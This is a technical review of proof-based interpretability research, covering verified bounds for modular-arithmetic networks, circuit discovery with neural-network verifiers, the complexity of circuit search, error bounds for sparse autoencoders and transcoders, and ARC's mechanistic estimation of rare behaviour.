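This explanation makes it possible to bound the MLP's error from its weights. The curve under the integral never changes by more than 2 per unit of angle, so at any point in a rectangle the error is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these limits over all the rectangles bounds the total error. The bound depends only on the neurons' phases and weights, so a single pass through the neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. For N evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, it is 2π²/N, which shrinks as the network gets wider. Yip and colleagues add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

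The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons plus p. Brute force has to run the whole MLP on p² pairs. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the integral's average size:

| Frequency | Actual error, from running every case | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound of 100 percent would be no better than assuming that the MLP outputs zero, so these bounds show that the explanation accounts for some of what the MLP does. But they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. The team could not calculate this cancellation without a lot of computation, and the shorter proofs about the largest-number network failed for the same reason.

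The bound also leaves out the MLP's constants, the weaker frequencies and the path around the MLP, so it does not prove that the network answers even one sum correctly. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound on the scores as future work.

The weaker frequencies turned out to matter. The clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in this network's scores and the pizza formula only 86 percent, although the network has fixed attention and its main mechanism is a pizza. The team traced the discrepancy to a weak second response in most neurons at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

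−cos(2πk(a − b)/p)·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For 3 and 6 modulo 7, where the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, the first factor is +0.90 and strengthens the right answer. For 4 and 5, where the right answer doesn't need strengthening, it is −0.62. The correction evens out the pizza algorithm's scores until they resemble the clock algorithm's, so a researcher who looked only at the outputs would have identified the wrong algorithm.

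The integral explanation does not fit every network. In 100 of the 151 networks the team trained, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to double the input phases at all the main frequencies. The team checked 358 combinations of network and frequency from the 100 networks and found that the actual error was small in 82 percent. For these, the median bound on the integration error was 47 percent of the integral's average size.

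### Rival explanations for permutations

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S5, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row gives another rearrangement, and the result can depend on their order. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the result for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements.

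Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they did not explain how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network works by elimination. In their account, each neuron is inactive when the correct answer belongs to a particular set, such as all rearrangements that move object 2 to position 4. When the neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer in that set.

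Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The network stores small sets of vectors, and every rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within each set. In the simplest case, a set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for each pair of vectors and sums over all the pairs. Shuffling the vectors changes the order of the terms but not the sum, much as shifting φ around a full circle leaves the integral unchanged. In an idealised network of this form, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin on every input, so checking one input is enough to verify them all.

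The proof method from the largest-number network allows a fair comparison of explanations, because a wrong explanation can never raise the certified accuracy above the true accuracy. For modular addition, the program builds an idealised network from the weights and a proposed explanation. It counts an input as correct only if the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than the possible difference between the idealised and real scores.

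| Method | Average certified accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Elimination | 0% | not given |
| Shuffled vectors, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Shuffled vectors, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | not given |

Although certified accuracy averaged 50.4 percent, it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, a vector that should be the same for all the neurons in a set varied between them. These networks also had larger weights and higher loss, so training had probably stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either defect breaks the argument that all inputs have the same lead. The explanation failed to fit 48 percent of networks trained on rearrangements of four objects, and 78 percent of those trained on A5,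 the half of S5 that can be made with an even number of swaps.

All 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier teams described, so those descriptions were true but insufficient. Wu and colleagues discovered how much they did not understand only when their proofs failed, because experiments on activations and weights had not exposed the problem. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add modulo 53, where elimination is impossible because 53 is prime and the required sets do not exist. The effects still went in the same directions. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero on both tasks, and reversing both signs left it intact.

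The zero for elimination is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal idea into a calculation, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strict. Their own explanation let them certify which answer scores highest, but it gave no meaningful bound on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is.

### Multiplication, images and more layers

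Later work extends the descriptions much further than the proofs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) explains a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. An earlier study analysed the numbers in their usual order and found that such networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. A pattern appears when the numbers are ordered as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 9, subtract 6 because the powers repeat after six steps, and look up 3³, which is 6. The network does the equivalent with a clock for the exponents.

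*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a less artificial network, an image generator that takes pictures of two numbers and draws a picture of their sum. The attention layer contains the separate sines and cosines, and the MLP contains their products. This suggests that the algorithm is not limited to tiny transformers with numbers as tokens, but the task is still modular addition and the evidence is experimental.

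For networks with several layers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single scheme that covers the clock, the pizza and other variants. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. This shared description helps compare networks, but it does not bound the error of any particular one.

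Theorists have also begun to explain why the neurons' phases and frequencies spread out. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how a two-layer network's random starting weights determine each neuron's final frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks with random phases almost surely become perfectly accurate as their width approaches infinity. That theorem is about constructed weights, so applying it to a trained network of 512 neurons would still require a bound on how much the trained weights differ from the constructed ones.

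All the proofs about trained networks described here concern a single hidden layer, and people had to devise them by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is related to the transcoder and finds features shared between layers. Each proof would bound the error that each layer adds and the factor by which the next layer could magnify it. The paper presents this as possible in principle, but worst-case errors could still compound over many layers.

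## Circuits proved correct over a region of inputs

For modular addition, people had to work out a mechanism by hand before they could prove anything about it. Without that work, a verifier can still prove a more modest claim, that a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the network that contains it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) builds such proofs into the search for circuits. Its algorithm, like ACDC, tries to remove components one at a time. ACDC accepts a removal if the outputs change little on sample prompts, whereas this algorithm accepts it only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the outputs stay close over a whole region of inputs.

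### Two guarantees

Let f_G(z) be the output of the full network on an input z. Let f_C(z | α) be the output of the circuit on z when every component outside the circuit is stuck at the values α, which are often all zero. The first guarantee covers changes to the input:

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region Z

The region consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs. For images, a neighbourhood contains every image in which each pixel value is within ε of the original.

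For example, the network g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5·ReLU(x − 100) has three units. A circuit that keeps the first two and fixes the third at zero computes |x|, so it differs from g by 5·ReLU(x − 100). This difference is at most 0.5 for x between 99 and 100.1, so the guarantee holds there for any δ of 0.5 or more.

The second guarantee addresses the dispute over what to put in place of the removed components. It fixes the input at one of the chosen inputs, x, and lets the removed components take any values they could have in the region:

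|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that occurs in the network on some input in Z

In g, the third unit takes every value from 0 to 5 as the input goes from 99 to 101, so the circuit can output anything from 100 to 105 at x = 100. Since g outputs 100 there, the guarantee needs a δ of at least 5. Replacing the unit with zero would have made the match look perfect.

### Stacking the network and the circuit

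Verifiers check one network at a time, but both guarantees compare two networks. Hadad and colleagues therefore stack the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For the first guarantee, both halves receive the same input, and constants replace the components removed from the circuit. The verifier then has to prove that two outputs of a single network never differ by more than δ, which is an ordinary verification problem.

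Because the halves share their input, their difference can be bounded more tightly. For x between 99 and 100, separate ranges for g and the circuit would show only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN retain the dependence on the shared x and give a difference of exactly 0.

For the second guarantee, the halves receive different inputs. The full network runs on any z in the region, and the circuit runs on x. Extra connections carry the full network's values for the removed components to the matching places in the circuit. The verifier compares the circuit's output with f_G(x), which the researchers compute beforehand. Proving both guarantees together takes three stacked copies, one to supply the replacement values, one to compute the reference output, and one to run the circuit.

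### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always satisfies the first guarantee, so a useful circuit also has to be small. "Minimal" can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

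Equal bits cancel under XOR, so the second and third components cancel each other, as do the fourth and fifth, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as correct if it also outputs x₂ in all four cases.

| Grade | Requirement for a correct circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
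| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Removing only v₂ or only v₃ breaks the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, because nothing cancels the one that remains. Removing both does not break it. Together, v₂ and v₄ compute x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, and neither works without the other, but v₁ also computes x₂ by itself.

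The basic search is a greedy algorithm. It goes through the components once and removes each one if the rest still pass the test. In this example it can remove v₆ and nothing else, whatever the order, so it returns five components where one would do. A more thorough version repeats the pass until no single removal succeeds. This guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. It would not help here, because the five-component circuit is already locally minimal. (Hadad and colleagues use that circuit as their example of quasi-minimality, which undersells it.)

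### Monotonicity

The greedy algorithm gets stuck because adding a component can make a correct circuit incorrect. For example, v₁ alone is correct, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. A test is monotonic if any circuit containing a passing circuit also passes.

If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit contained a smaller one that passes, and let c be a component of the final circuit that the smaller one lacks. The algorithm kept c because the components remaining without it failed the test. But those components included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they should have passed, which is a contradiction.

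Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both guarantees together gives a monotonic test under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the replacement values must include the input region. Second, the activations must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the region must produce the whole combination. A component added to the circuit then computes a value that the smaller circuit's guarantees already covered as a replacement, so the larger circuit introduces no new cases.

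The second condition is extremely hard to meet. Over the inputs from −1 to 1, each unit of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs 1 somewhere, but no input makes both output 1. The condition is even harder to meet in networks with several layers, because the first layer's values determine the second layer's. No input can combine the first layer's values for one image with the second layer's values for another, unless the second layer's values are the same for both. Taken literally, the condition holds only if every layer after the first is constant over the region. Hadad and colleagues do not report checking the condition on their trained networks, so the theorem does not establish that their circuits are subset-minimal. This does not affect the proofs of agreement, because the verifier checks every removal separately.

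Monotonicity also gives a way to search for the smallest passing circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network makes the test fail. Under a monotonic test, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a smallest passing circuit. If the blocking sets were {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}, the answer would be {a, d}. Listing all blocking sets takes too long, so the team listed only those with up to three components. The smallest collection found this way may fail the test, but its size is still a lower limit for any passing circuit. Even this shorter search took thousands of verifier calls per image. In runs on 50 images of handwritten digits, no circuit was smaller than the limit, and some greedy circuits matched it. These results fit what monotonicity would predict but do not prove that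 it holds.

### Results on four image networks

The team tested small networks on four tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs, and TaxiNet, in which the network estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The components were neurons in the digit networks and filters in the rest. A filter is a small pattern detector that a network applies across the whole image.

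Each circuit had to work for three images, usually of the same class. The baseline used the same greedy algorithm but tested each removal only on the three original images. The verifier then checked whether the resulting circuits satisfied the first guarantee over the neighbourhoods.

| Task | Components in network | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average search time, proved |
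|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The proved circuits held in 100 percent of cases because the method accepts only removals it can prove. The results for the sampled circuits are more informative. Most of them failed, and fixing them took only a few more components. On MNIST, the proved circuits included an average of 4.1 neurons that were missing from the sampled ones, and left out an average of only 0.8 that the sampled ones had.

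The new method was slower than the sampled searches, which took less than a third of a second on average. The comparison also somewhat favors the new method. The baseline used no altered images, and a quick search for counterexamples within the region might have closed part of the gap in much less time. The verifier had a limit of 45 seconds per query. If it reaches that limit during the search, the component being tested stays in the circuit even if it is unnecessary.

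The results for the second guarantee were similar. It held in 33 to 63 percent of cases for circuits found by replacing components with zeros or averages, and in all cases for the proved circuits. On CIFAR-10, however, the proved circuits took about 90 minutes each to find. They kept about 66 of the 72 filters, with a stricter δ of 0.1, so they did not simplify the network much.

### What the guarantees cover

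The regions are tiny. For traffic signs, ε was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is about a quarter of the smallest step between values in an ordinary image file, so the region would contain no other image that such a file could store. With larger regions, the proved circuits included most of the network. When the team doubled ε on TaxiNet to 0.01, the circuits kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

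The tolerance is also generous. In the main classifier experiments, δ limited only the change in the correct class's score. The limit was 2 points for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. The other scores could change freely, so a circuit could satisfy the guarantee and still misclassify a digit. When the team required all ten digit scores to stay within 4 points, the proved circuits kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons. Part of this increase was unavoidable because ten of those neurons are the outputs.

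For the second guarantee, the experiments replaced the values of the removed components with values from slightly altered versions of the same image. Passing this test therefore shows that small variations in the removed components hardly matter, which is much weaker than showing that the components themselves hardly matter. If the region shrinks to the image itself, the removed components keep their original values, and even an empty circuit passes. In one run that required both guarantees, the search for the smallest circuit did return an empty one, which the team excluded from the results.

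The verifier proves that the circuit as a whole stays close to the network, but an engineer would still have to work out what the remaining components do. For one photograph of a bird, the proved circuit had a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. Of the filters kept in that layer, only this one had strong positive activations where an adversarial change to the image was concentrated. Hadad and colleagues suggest informally that it may have stabilised the circuit.

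### Attempts at the scale of GPT-2

Some researchers have tried to prove smaller claims about larger models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the vectors representing the input tokens change slightly. They tested two heads of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had classified as duplicate-token heads. For changes within a radius of 0.0005, they could certify one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one prompt.

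Inspecting single inputs would reveal some of this gap, although Zhang and colleagues say it would not. The second head attended as expected on only 36 of the unaltered prompts, compared with 60 for the first. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that the attention changes, since the bounds may be too loose. No other text lies within the region, because even a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token.

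For text, a finite list of prompts may be a more natural domain. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For each connection, the proof includes prompts whose answer changes when that connection is removed. The circuit belongs to a model the size of GPT-2 that Somani had rebuilt to be easier to verify, partly by replacing attention heads with short programs. On a closely related task with brackets, the only circuit that was exactly right kept all 144 attention heads.

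### How hard it is to find circuits

Better verifiers would help, but the search for circuits is itself hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how much computation this search requires in MLPs. The basic problem is to find a circuit below a given size that produces the same output as the network.

This problem is NP-complete even for a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on every input is difficult because that requires ruling out a counterexample anywhere in the domain. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset so often fail elsewhere.

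| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that is enough by itself | NP-complete | Harder class (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Find a small group whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small group that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit that is enough by itself | Fast | Unknown |

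Adolfi and colleagues proved that the computation required is unlikely to stay manageable even in shallow networks, and that limiting the size of the weights or of the circuit does not remove the difficulty. Under standard assumptions, they also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

Some less demanding searches are easy, such as finding neurons that are strongly active on one set of inputs and not on another, or finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input. For the second, if the components are removed one at a time in any order, the output starts out correct and presumably ends up wrong, so at some point removing one more component makes it wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million components. The circuit left just before that point has one component that is certainly necessary,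 but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues also tried this method, and it was the fastest of their searches but produced larger circuits, and each test was still a full verification problem.

ACDC runs fast enough that it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it can find something like a quasi-minimal circuit, which would explain why its circuits are often useful but contain unnecessary parts.

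These results cover the worst case, so they do not show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. Verification is NP-complete too, but verifiers often succeed on trained networks. Solvers for logic puzzles do well on many practical problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input circuit problem into such a puzzle. Their analysis requires exact agreement and leaves approximate outputs to future work, so it does not directly cover a circuit that only has to stay within δ.

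They accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, such as redundancy, but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The searches by Hadad and colleagues finished, which is mildly encouraging, but their largest network had only 72 components. To find out whether trained networks are easier to search than the worst case, researchers would have to measure how search time grows across trained networks of very different sizes.

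## Bounds on the gap between a language model and its replacement

Language models are far too large for the circuit searches that Hadad and colleagues ran on image networks. Researchers usually interpret language models through replacement networks. The correction that makes an attribution graph exact applies to only one prompt. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound a replacement's error over a whole set of activations, working one layer at a time and mainly on GPT-2 small.

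### Sets of activations from paraphrases

The criterion is again δ-equivalence, which allows no entry of a replacement's output to be off by more than δ. For a sparse autoencoder, which should return its own input, the condition is

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the set.

Ladner and Althoff wanted the set to cover different ways of saying the same thing. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and, in each, chose a target word with many meanings. They then varied the words before the target in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They ran the variants through the model, recorded the target word's activation vector at each layer, and took the smallest box containing all the recorded vectors.

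For example, if two variants gave the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 3), the box would contain every vector with a first entry from 1 to 2 and a second entry from 3 to 4. That includes (2, 4), which neither variant produced. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, so a box has up to 2^768 corners, or about 10^231. Most of the points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence.

### The difference network

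Like Hadad and colleagues, Ladner and Althoff combine the two networks they want to compare into one. Their difference network subtracts a transcoder's output from the MLP's, and a verifier bounds the result. For an autoencoder, the network subtracts the autoencoder's output from the unchanged activation.

Suppose an autoencoder for single numbers computes ReLU(h − 0.1), and h ranges from 0 to 1. Its error, h − ReLU(h − 0.1), is never more than 0.1. The verifier bounds the ReLU with straight lines:

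0.9h − 0.09 ≤ ReLU(h − 0.1) ≤ 0.9h

Subtracting these from h leaves an error between 0.1h and 0.1h + 0.09, so the verifier can prove that a δ of 0.19 is valid. A search for bad inputs would find an error of 0.1. The smallest valid δ therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.19. Ladner and Althoff report both kinds of bound.

The GPT-2 autoencoder has 24,576 features, and tracking them all would be slow. But it has only one nonlinear layer, so simple interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's input over a box. Once the verifier has chosen a line for every feature, it can multiply the matrices on either side into a single 768-by-768 matrix, which takes about 32 times less computation than tracking every feature. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff checked the mathematics of their additions in Lean, but the result still depends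 on the underlying verifier, CORA.

### The gap by layer

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the median proved bound on the error was below 1. Paraphrasing a sentence changes the model's own activations by similar amounts, so even an error within this bound could be as large as the differences an auditor wants to interpret.

The gap grew in later layers. The errors that the search found also grew, so loose bounds from the verifier are not the only reason. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation instead of returning their input.

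Ladner and Althoff found the same trend with depth in autoencoders for Llama, Gemma and a Qwen model. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median proved bound was 0.225 for one-word changes and 1.935 for full rephrasings. The largest errors the search found had medians of 0.055 and 0.187, respectively. The autoencoder at that layer keeps only its 32 strongest features on each input. For almost all of its 131,072 features, the verifier could not determine whether the autoencoder would keep or drop them over the boxes for full rephrasings.

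### Features that change under paraphrase

An interpretation depends on which features are active, so Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the 20 strongest features stay the same. They measured overlap as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. An overlap of 0.27 means the two top-20 lists share about eight or nine features, and 0.05 means they share about two. The table gives the result for each model's worst layer.

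| Replacement | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
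| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

These figures give the largest change in the top 20 that a search found within each box, not the change between a sentence and its actual paraphrases. The activation that caused the largest change may not come from any real sentence.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested real paraphrases on autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 that keep a fixed number of features per input. Common features, which are active on at least half of inputs, stayed active after paraphrasing in 95.6 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the autoencoder's size. Rare features, which are active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, stayed active in 58.5 to 65 percent. The rare features matter more here because a feature that is active half the time gives little information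 about a particular sentence. Autoencoders that kept more features per input reconstructed activations more accurately, but their rare features were less stable. Changing the training raised the stability of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

Ranking is also a sensitive measure, because a tiny change can swap the 20th and 21st features if they are almost equally strong. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that removing a single feature at one layer changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Many unselected features were just below the cutoff. But such swaps can't fully explain an overlap of 0.05, which requires almost all of the strongest features to drop out of the top 20.

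The more serious confound is that 21 percent of the one-word changes alter GPT-2's own next-token prediction. A faithful replacement should show different features when the model computes something different. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and attribute much of the instability to GPT-2. Researchers could start to separate the model's instability from the replacement's by measuring overlap only on paraphrases that leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged.

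High overlap would not be enough either, because a replacement that always showed the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap score, yet we would learn nothing about the model from it. For this reason, Ladner and Althoff also bound the error.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training penalises errors on recorded activations. Their version also calculates the set of outputs that a whole box could produce and penalises its size:

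loss = 0.9 · (reconstruction error) + 0.1 · (size of the output set)

Retraining the autoencoder lowered the proved bound by about 90 percent, to a median of about 50. The average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9, so the improvement did not come from using more features.

A bound of 50 is still very weak. In the median test sentence, no entry of the activation vector is more than 0.69 from the centre of the box. A stand-in that always returned the centre would therefore be δ-equivalent for δ = 0.69. This stand-in would need a different centre for every sentence, but the comparison shows that the bound guarantees little about changes within a box.

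Retraining also made the bound worse close to the original sentences. When the boxes extended 0.01 in each direction, retraining raised the median bound from 11.0 to 30.4. At a distance of 0.1, it lowered the median from 320 to 95.

The feature ranges also guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could match its lowest value in the box. Only two or three of the original top 20 met this condition. The test is conservative, because the other features might not all reach their highest values on the same input. It also suits the retrained autoencoder poorly, because an average of only 13.9 features are active, so the top 20 must often include features that are off.

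### From one layer to the whole model

All these guarantees hold only for activations inside the boxes. A researcher could measure the error directly on the paraphrases used to build a box, without a verifier. The proof also covers every other activation in the box, but nothing shows that a new paraphrase will produce an activation inside it.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by linking the layers. They would start with a set containing every allowed combination of synonyms and prove that the first block of the model (attention and MLP) maps it into the second block's box. They would then prove that the second block maps its box into the third's, and so on. If every step succeeded, no allowed input could produce an activation outside the boxes, so the bound at each layer would hold for every allowed input.

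The steps do not succeed yet. Ladner and Althoff describe the current sets as "a bit too small", by a factor of five at layer 6. Their tests with boxes of uniform size suggest that this is a large shortfall, since extending the boxes from 0.1 to 0.5 in each direction raised the retrained autoencoder's median bound from 95 to about 18,000. A larger box at one layer also produces a larger set of outputs, so the next box may have to grow too. Ladner and Althoff suggest running the verifier for longer or retraining parts of the language model to be less sensitive. Retraining could help, but the proof would then apply to the altered model rather than the original.

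Even a complete chain would test each replacement on the model's own activations. If all the replacements ran together, each would receive the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose every replacement is accurate to within 0.01, but each layer can double any difference in its input. After 12 layers, the bound on the error would be

0.01 · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^11) = 40.95.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes between tests that give each replacement the original model's activations and tests that let errors accumulate. An exact replacement would get similar results on both.

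### Smaller regions and average errors

Other researchers have obtained weaker guarantees about a whole model. Zhang and colleagues, who certified the behaviour of single attention heads, also bounded GPT-2's output from its input vectors. They certified that the most likely next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 90 percent of 50 samples, and ahead of the rest of the vocabulary for 40 percent. The region of input vectors again contained no other text, and the calculation relied on an error estimated from samples and doubled for safety. A search found no counterexamples, but this is weaker than a proof.

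Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound an average instead of a worst case. They replace the activation at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. With high probability, the original model's average prediction loss is no more than the sum of:

- the average loss with the reconstruction, measured on a test sample
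- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes
- an allowance for features that did not occur in an earlier calibration sample
- an allowance for sampling error

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count their bound on a model's loss as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed this test, but it is easy to pass, since equal guessing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the original model directly would give a tighter bound on its loss, but their bound is meant to show how much predictive information the reconstruction preserves.

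Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that later layers of Llama-3-8B were easier to certify, whereas Ladner and Althoff found larger gaps in later layers. These results are compatible because Ladner and Althoff bound the largest error in any entry of the vector, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the average effect on predictions. An error late in the model also passes through fewer layers that could amplify it.

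### Features that a small gap can hide

A replacement can have a small δ and still be unreadable. Because h = ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), an autoencoder with two features for each of GPT-2's 768 entries could return every vector exactly, giving a δ of zero on every input. But its features would only be the positive and negative parts of the original entries. The bound is useful for interpretation only if the features are also few and meaningful.

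A replacement can also be accurate but lack an important feature. Suppose the model has a direction for "this request is dangerous" that adds 0.5 to one entry of the residual stream. A replacement that omits this direction can still be δ-equivalent for δ = 1, even if later layers use it to determine whether the model refuses. The bound also does not rule out a missing feature that is never active within the box.

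Ladner and Althoff warn that a set of features that is too narrow might never represent an unsafe feature. They suggest treating a gap that stays large despite training as a sign that the replacement has too few features. This is a reasonable diagnostic, but a small gap does not show that the set of features is complete.

Proofs about individual features are at an earlier stage. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) proves conditions under which the claim that an autoencoder has found a particular feature still holds after the autoencoder changes. In the paper's small synthetic tests, where the true features were known, these conditions gave no useful guarantee for any feature across separately trained autoencoders.

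## Estimates deduced from the weights in place of proofs

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case at every step, and over many steps those allowances can make its bound useless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has given up the certainty of a proof and wants to estimate how a network behaves on average, including how often it does something rare and dangerous. It still wants to deduce these estimates from the network's structure instead of generalising from test runs. Estimates deduced this way are called mechanistic estimates.

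### The presumption of independence

Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^-6 · 10^-6 · 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Finding one case by running the network on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. A few million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, which can then be multiplied. This example, from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product.

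In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose that when we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we should by default multiply their averages to estimate the average of their product. That is, we estimate E[XY] as E[X]·E[Y], where E stands for the average. Anyone who later finds a connection between X and Y has to revise the estimate.

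Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Known connections raise this estimate by about 30 percent, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Assuming independence also predicts equally many prime pairs x and x + 1, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in these arguments account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

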